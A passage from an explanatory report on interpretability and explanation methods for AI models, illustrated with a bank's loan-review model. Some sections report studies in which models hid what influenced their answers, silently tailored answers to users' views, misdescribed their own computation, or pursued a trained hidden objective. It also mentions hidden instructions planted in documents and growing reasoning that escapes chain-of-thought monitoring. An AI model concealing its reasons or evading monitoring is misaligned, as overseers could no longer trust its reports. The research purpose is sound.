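The next layer calculates how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's activity by the concept's number for that neuron in the table, adding the two results, and treating a negative total as zero. If a file mentions only a mortgage, the activities are 1 and 0. The total is 1 for the mortgage and −0.5 for each of the other concepts, which counts as zero, so the results are correct. If the file mentions a mortgage and a car loan, the activities add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the result for both concepts is about 0.5 instead of 1. This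 error matters little if the two rarely occur together. But someone who studied only neuron 2 would find that car loans raise its activity and overdrafts lower it, for no obvious reason.

A network with thousands of neurons can hold far more patterns than it has neurons, with little interference between any two patterns. Small networks trained on artificial data learn such arrangements, but this doesn't prove that large language models do.

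*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can also have several meanings for other reasons. Two neurons might represent just two concepts, one when both activations rise together and the other when one activation rises as the other falls. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, although the concepts don't interfere with each other. Some concepts also don't correspond to a single pattern. For example, Goodfire cites a finding that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation.

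### Reading a known property with a probe

A *probe* is a small model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts some property of the input from a network's internal activity. The bank could use one to test whether its language model encodes that an applicant is self-employed. It would run the language model on 2,000 labelled loan files, record the activity of one layer at the end of each file, and fit a weight for each neuron to predict the label. If the probe classifies 98% of new files correctly, that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

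A probe may predict a property from a network's activations even if the network makes no use of that property. Because a probe can have thousands of weights, it may also have learned the property from its training examples with little help from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving words random labels and training the same kind of probe to predict them. A probe that does nearly as well on the random labels is poor evidence about what the network represents.

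A probe can test only for a property that someone has thought of and labeled examples of. A probe for self-employment, for example, can't reveal that the network responds to the applicant's handwriting.

### Splitting activity into internal features

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for internal features without labels. It is a second network that learns to copy the activity of one layer of the first, using a large stock of patterns of which only a few may be active at a time. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, it approximates the layer's activity h as

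h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, each f is how strongly that pattern is present (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training minimises

(size of the copying error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

A larger λ leads to fewer active features per token and a worse copy. In the debt example, a successful autoencoder would recover the three patterns from the activity of the two neurons. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is strongest and name it.

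In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was English text, Japanese text or a photograph.

A feature's name describes what activates it. To find out what the feature does, researchers change its value and let the rest of the calculation run. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies described the model as the bridge. The bank could try a less drastic test by running the model on two loan files that differ only in the word "self-employed". It would then copy one layer's activity from the second run into the first and check whether the summary changed.

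Unlike probes, these interventions test causes, but they can mislead too. An extreme setting puts the network in a state it would never reach on real text. Switching off a component can make it look unimportant when it isn't, because other parts may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one layer of a language model, later layers compensated by changing what they contributed.

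### Tracing one answer

Researchers trace circuits to see how a network gets from a question to an answer, which single features don't show. The best-known attempt is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first trained a *transcoder* with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so it can replace them. For one prompt at a time, the researchers then drew an *attribution graph*, in which each point is an active feature and each line shows how much one feature contributed to another. The contributions add up exactly because the researchers held parts of the calculation fixed, including the model's *attention*, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Any part of the neurons'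 output that the transcoder failed to reproduce appears in the graph as "error" points, which have no interpretation.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph showed these steps:

1. "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activated features that favour naming a capital.
3. Both groups together activated features that favour the word "Austin".

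The graph also showed a weaker direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". To check the main route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento", and with British Columbia features it changed to "Victoria". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step towards the answer, which nobody could have established from the answer alone.

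The method gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the share could be lower on a random sample of loan files. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. A graph takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model used one sentence in a file and not another. Anthropic said that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

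### Where the methods fell short

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2025) tested ways of detecting harmful intent in users' messages. An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of message it had not seen in training. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder did much worse. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of message but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still thought them useful for exploring what a model might contain. If the bank already knows what it wants to detect and has labelled examples, a probe is therefore the better starting point.

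One problem is *reconstruction error*, the activity that the autoencoder fails to copy. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then a leading model, and ran GPT-4 with the copied activity in place of the real activity. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An explanation based on these features leaves out whatever makes GPT-4 better than that weaker model, which may well include the abilities a buyer is paying for.

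The list of features also depends partly on the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activity from different starting points, and in one language model only about 30% of the features matched. A list from a single training run is therefore not a definitive inventory of the model's concepts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (December 2025), questions the evidence for internal explanations more generally. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A then common analysis tested thousands of locations in the salmon's brain without allowing for chance, and found regions that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues argue that feature attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce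 plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. For example, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had found that sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights scored about as well on a standard measure of interpretability as those trained on real models.

A random network still receives real text, so its activity reflects some of the text's structure, and a feature can respond to Korean without any learning. A sensible-looking label is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything, though this doesn't make the features of trained networks false. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. The Dallas experiment is stronger evidence than a list of labels because the researchers could predict which wrong answer each change should produce.

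### A network built to have small circuits

OpenAI researchers tried changing the network instead of the tools. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.)

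For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, they then removed parts of each model until only those needed for the task remained. On average, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. In an early layer, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. Much later in the model, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit does the task when everything else is removed, and the model fails at the task without the circuit.

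Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a longer text would dilute the average and make the model miscount, and it did. An explanation that lets people predict a new failure is much more useful than a label.

The experiment also provides the most direct measurement available, for text, of the accuracy gap between readable and ordinary models. At a given model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Larger sparse models had smaller circuits and predicted better, but training and running them took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of equal ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while current language models have billions or trillions.

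### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that much of this effort was based on a mistake. It claims that most neurons can be understood without an autoencoder, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped find the early evidence for superposition while at OpenAI.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata re-examined the old examples and found that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape common to both. Another famous example seemed to show InceptionV1 storing a car in a set of unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture,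 with the same size and training data. Smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either. They had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons gradually responding to more inputs during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, even though the final list of inputs looks arbitrary.

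For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the audit counted each direction, or "pole", separately:

| Neuron poles | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related ones | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

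In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Later work uses better models and tools, but also different criteria. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has a single function depends on how much weak activity the auditor counts and how broad a function may be, since a broad enough category can cover nearly any list of things. Cammarata regards the figures as a rough guide and acknowledges that they depend on such choices.

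*Media Monitor* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. He co-wrote the 2025 report that gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so he was not defending them. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also cited in *Media Monitor*, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

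Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton's is about how the whole model works and Cammarata's is about what its parts respond to. Similarly, anyone can read one of the thousand trees in the bank's model without understanding the whole model.

### What the November studies added

On 10 November, Goodfire published a fuller study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons, grouped into "experts", for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. The researchers identified roles by tracing what drives a neuron and what its output affects, so a neuron's activity on two very different texts could count as one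 role. They accept that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Finally, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

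These tests are much better than asking whether a label sounds right. But random text is an easy comparison for a neuron that responds to something rare. Suppose a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000, and its description is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the description would correctly match 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly match 4,995 others. The simulation also covered only strong activity, where descriptions work best.

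*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study of 23 November, looks at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention that name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

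They also found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. A reader could therefore understand what each neuron contributes but would still have many neurons to examine.

Larger models need more neurons for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The largest model has about 1.3 million neurons and needs nearly 290,000 of them for each token. A list of the neurons needed for one token, with one line per neuron, would fill almost 6,000 pages.

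Readable neurons would still be useful. The bank could search for neurons that respond to nationality, switch them off, and compare the summaries, without training an autoencoder or accounting for its errors. But a list of what each neuron does would not explain how thousands of them combine, or why the model's attention went to one page of a file. Descriptions based on existing text may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Predicting how neurons respond to ordinary text is easier than anticipating harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, which was one of the field's original aims, according to testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

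### Inside a tabular foundation model

A tabular foundation model learned from other tables, so its weights contain no rule for the bank's loans. That rule exists only in the network's activity while it processes the past loans and the new application. If the bank adds last month's loans, the rule may change even though the weights stay the same.

Researchers have only begun to study this activity. *TabPFN Through the Looking Glass* (2026) used probes to study TabPFN, an earlier model from Prior Labs, on artificial tables whose outcomes followed known formulas. The probes found signs of the formula's weights, intermediate results, and the final answer in layers well before the last. This suggests that the network works out something like a formula from the examples, at least when a simple formula exists. The finding is far from explaining how such a network forecasts real defaults, and probes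 alone can't show that the network uses the information they find.

The bank can learn something more practical, which past borrowers an applicant's forecast depends on, without looking inside the network. It can leave out some past loans, rerun the forecast and see whether it changes. This is faster than with a model that has to be retrained each time, because this model needs no retraining. The method works even if the supplier offers only online access, whereas probes and circuit tracing require access to the network's internal activity.

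### Requirements these methods can meet

Internal methods are most dependable when the requirement specifies one property and a way to test for it. Suppose applicants might hide instructions to the language model in their documents, such as a line in white text telling it to praise their finances. The bank could require a probe that catches 95% of 500 planted instructions and raises a false alarm on no more than 1% of 5,000 ordinary files. A probe could plausibly meet this requirement, and the bank would know if it didn't. However, the probe would only flag hidden instructions and wouldn't explain how the model writes a summary.

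A requirement that summaries not depend on nationality is harder to check. The bank should first change the nationality stated in each file and rerun the model. If the model could infer nationality from names or addresses, the bank can also use a probe to find a pattern inside the model that represents nationality, remove that pattern and see whether the summaries change. If they do, they depend on nationality, but an unchanged summary would not rule out a dependence, because the model might also represent nationality in another way.

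The methods can also help people look for problems without knowing in advance what they are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded, some with the help of a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. The training data helped too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success came from examining the model's internal workings. A buyer could reasonably ask a supplier to give auditors both the parameters and the training data.

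No current method can fully and faithfully explain why a large language model wrote a particular summary. If the bank wanted traced circuits for 500 summaries each quarter, the work would take 1,500 hours at three hours per summary. At Anthropic's success rate of about 25%, about 125 of the results would be satisfying, but even these would be partial explanations. Loan files are also far longer than the prompts in Anthropic's study.

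## Asking a language model to explain itself

The simplest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Suppose the bank's model summarises a loan file and recommends that a senior officer review it. If a loan officer asks why, the model generates a reply within seconds, stating that the applicant's income has fallen and that the repayments would take up almost half of it. The officer can understand this without any training, and this method works even if the supplier runs the model on its own computers. But the model produces the reply by predicting suitable text, as it does with everything it writes, so the reasons may be true of the applicant without having led to the recommendation.

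### Before the answer or after it

A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text can affect the answer. An explanation that the model writes afterwards cannot affect that answer and can only report, perhaps wrongly, how the model reached it.

The best-known example comes from the study that traced the answer about Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. Two routes worked in parallel. One estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to calculate the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had learned to explain addition from people's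 descriptions of it, but it had learned to add in a different way.

A buyer may not see the chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the raw text, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. Another model call may write the summary, so the bank would have to trust that call too.

### The hint test

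Nobody can compare a chain of thought with everything the network computes. Researchers therefore add an influence of their own and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

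Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version, in which the first option was the correct answer to every example in the prompt. The models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option for the new question too, but gave other grounds in their reasoning.

Anthropic researchers applied the test in 2025 to models trained to reason at length before answering. They found, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which some models wrote that they saw no hints in the question, even though hints had demonstrably affected their answers.

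Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs, about 29% of the total. A language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of the model made little difference. The kind of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the method of judging:

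| Hint | Acknowledged, according to one judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| Hidden tags give this as the answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79% | 88% |

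The second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed. The single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Most of the difference in the second row probably comes from chains of thought that mention the professor and then present the answer as the model's own conclusion. A supplier could truthfully quote either 54% or 97% for the same chains of thought.

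DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. These rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one test, but they don't measure a fixed property of a model.

The test also has a weakness in principle. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might only lead the model to examine option B more closely, and the arguments it then writes for B could determine its answer. A model with low confidence in its original answer might also have switched to B by chance. The test would count both cases as unfaithful.

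### Hints that arrive in a document

The bank's model would rarely see a note about a Stanford professor, but it might retrieve an email in which a manager makes clear which recommendation they want. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's views. The signs came either in the user's message or from a tool the model appeared to have called. The signs were either a plain summary of the user's views or material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

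Between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the user's views, depending on how the model received them. Gema and colleagues then counted how often the model recorded a decision to tailor the answer in its chain of thought. All 15 models did this less often when the views came from a tool than when they came from a message, and less often when the model had to infer the views rather than being told them. The share of answers that followed the user's views without any record of that decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools than for messages.

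Telling the models to name every source and say how it shaped the answer did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the difference between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models did more silent tailoring in response to messages, which is no improvement. A bank that puts this instruction in its prompt should not assume that the model follows it.

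### When the text has to do the work

Chains of thought are better evidence when the model couldn't have reached the answer without them. A network performs a limited number of steps for each word, so for a long enough calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. To work out a repayment schedule over 240 months, a model might write out each month's balance. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that such text gives people a unique opportunity to notice when an AI system intends to misbehave, though they would still miss some misbehaviour.

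Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether models use their written reasoning to reach their answers. The researchers inserted mistakes into the reasoning, or reworded it, and checked whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

The difference also appears when a user suggests a wrong answer. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a fully trained model called Tulu gave in to the suggestion on 90% of arithmetic questions and 96% of factual questions when it answered without written reasoning. With a chain of thought, it gave in on only 1% of the arithmetic questions but still on 65% of the factual ones. Working through a sum produces the right answer whatever the user suggested, but a model can easily write a paragraph supporting a false fact. In 109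 chains of thought where Tulu or a similar model ended with the suggested factual answer, a keyword search and a closer reading found no reference to the suggestion.

A hint can also make the written steps unnecessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested which steps affected the answers to 100 questions. At least one step affected the answer in 58% of responses when the prompt had no hint, and in 15% when it had one. The steps that had no effect might look just as reasonable to a reader.

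Deciding whether a loan file deserves a second look is more like answering a factual question than doing a long sum. The chain of thought may be reliable where the model calculates the repayments, but much less so where it weighs them against the applicant's job history. Even when a model has to write out its steps to solve a problem, the text can show the steps and omit the motive. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) treats steps and motive as separate things to monitor.

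### Models need to write less

Language models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published in December 2026, lists this among several changes that are making the models harder to monitor. It comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models before their release, and reports that many of the properties that let people monitor them are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

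This is partly a side effect of making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Developers want better prediction for its own sake, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep the reasoning visible. Wang and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

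Training might counteract some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is more informative about its output. This helped in three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative, and it also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models without that problem. But a text can predict an answer well and still give the wrong reason for it. For example, a chain of thought that states early on that the file needs a senior officer would be very informative about the recommendation, whatever had caused the model to make it.

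A test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, so if the bank relies on chains of thought, it has to repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model.

### Testing explanations written afterwards

An explanation written after the answer can still be useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this on 18 models, mostly with records much like a loan file. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision for a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

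(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained some information about how they decide. But 5 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and said it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

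This kind of failure would worry a lender, though it may not be typical. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think most failures occur because complicated reasoning is hard to put into words, not because the explanations are hiding bias.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These substitutes scored 28 to 33%, and the models' own explanations scored only 2 to 4 percentage points higher. So most of an explanation's value comes from giving a sensible reason why any capable model might give that answer.

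The bank can also ask the model what change to the file would have reversed its recommendation, then check the answer by making that change and running the model once more. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models this way and found that the share of suggested changes that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

### Whether models can observe themselves

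The small advantage of a model's own explanations raises the question of whether it has any special knowledge of what happens inside it, which philosophers call *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you do and say. If a language model lacks this access, its account of its reasons is a guess that an outsider with the same information could make equally well.

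The evidence is mixed on whether language models can explain themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first's from examples. The first did better, which suggests that it used information its behaviour didn't reveal. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgments about whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

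In a more direct test, researchers insert the activity pattern for a concept into a network and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a success only if the model reports the insertion before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could infer the insertion from its own words. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question tests of this type. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal activity from changes to the text they were reading, so a model may only be detecting that something is odd. In a second type of test, models had to predict labels based on their own internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

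Even if models do have some privileged access, nobody has shown that it extends to the reasons for a particular recommendation.

### Requirements that a model's own account can meet

A model's account of itself is most useful when the reader can check every claim in it. The loan officer can check in the file that the applicant's income fell and recalculate the repayments as a share of it. If both claims are right and the officer thinks they justify a review, the officer can order one for those reasons, and how the network arrived at them matters much less. The officer still has to read the file for facts that the model left out, because a list of true statements can be one-sided.

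The same account can't show that the bank treated the applicant fairly. A statement that nationality played no part is weak evidence when it comes from a system that can misdescribe how it added two numbers. The account also wouldn't satisfy the Court of Justice, which requires a description of the procedure the company "actually applied", or an investigator who needs to know what caused an error. For those purposes, the bank has to rerun the model on changed files or examine its internal activity. A convincing explanation may do harm if it persuades the officer to skip these checks.

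The bank could put these limits into its requirement:

The model lists its reasons for each file it refers to a senior officer, and the page that supports each reason. The loan officer confirms every fact and calculation before using it. Each quarter, an auditor takes 200 such files, changes all the listed facts to ones that favour the applicant, and reruns the model. The recommendation must change in at least 190 of the 200 files.

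If the model still recommends a review after all its stated reasons are removed, something else in the file is enough to produce the recommendation. The audit would not identify it, but would show the bank which files to investigate.

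## Testing whether people understand the explanation

The bank's refusal letter can describe the model accurately and still be useless to the applicant. Suppose the bank writes that it would have approved the loan at a debt ratio of 0.21 instead of 0.4. An applicant who owes €4,000 on a credit limit of €10,000 has to work out that this means paying off €1,900, and someone who has never heard of a debt ratio may give up. The quarterly audit only checks the letter against the model, so the bank also has to give the letter to people and ask them to use it to complete a task.

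### What to ask people to do

Most tests use one of four tasks, each of which matches a different reason for wanting an explanation:

| Task | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's output for a new case | Staff who approve the model say which of ten new applications it will refuse |
| Notice that the model is wrong | A loan officer sees a forecast based on a mistyped income |
| Make a better decision with the model's help | A loan officer decides on past applications whose outcomes the bank knows |
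| Say what would change the output | An applicant says how much debt to pay off |

Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. An officer might predict a formula's output perfectly, including its mistakes, and still accept those mistakes. The bank should therefore test each audience on the task that the bank's explanation requirement implies for that audience.

### A flat with three bathrooms

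*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people a simple model's weights helps them use it well. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its forecasts. Everyone got the same flats and, on the flats used to compare the groups, the same forecasts, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

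The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. Those with a model guessed what it would forecast for each flat, saw the forecast, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input model with its weights ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) were by far the best at guessing their model's forecasts. Judging from the published test statistics, they led the other groups by almost 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much people in the same group differ). But their own estimates followed the model no more closely than those of people who saw only the forecasts of the eight-input model. On ordinary flats, people would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

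The last flat was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and a model that adds $350,000 per bathroom will badly overprice it. People who saw the model's weights corrected the forecast less than people who didn't, even though seeing the bathroom weight should have helped them notice the error. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.35 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices. Results for a less odd flat, with two bathrooms, were mixed.

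The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the flat. In the final experiment, they warned some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people who saw no warning worse at correcting the model, by about 0.35 standard deviations, but made no significant difference for those who saw it. Visible weights also did no harm in an experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. A bank could easily use both remedies, by flagging unusual applications and by asking loan officers for their own view first.

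The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and they used only one kind of model. The visible weights did help the researchers find errors, because they designed the odd flats by looking at the weight for bathrooms. A readable model may be more useful to an expert searching for faults than to a user working through many cases.

### Explanations that make people agree

Many studies have reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the studies they reviewed were flawed because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, but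 using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. The tasks were judging whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, and answering 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people online, paid them extra for right answers, and ended with about 100 in each group. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases from the review or, for the logic questions, a short argument written by a person.

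On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. People who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. No type of explanation significantly improved on showing only the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an argument for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so an explanation that raised people's accuracy by 2 points on those 42 and lowered it by 10 points on the other 8 would leave their overall accuracy almost unchanged. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong advice *over-reliance*. A bank will miss this problem unless it measures people's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

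On the book reviews, the explanations instead helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious, so people learned to trust it less. The researchers also tried showing people the reasons for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one.

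SHAP also did not reliably improve decisions in the 2026 trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, where some participants were professional fraud analysts. The poor results with amateurs recruited online are therefore unlikely to be wholly due to amateurs being bad at using explanations.

### Are interpretable models easier to understand?

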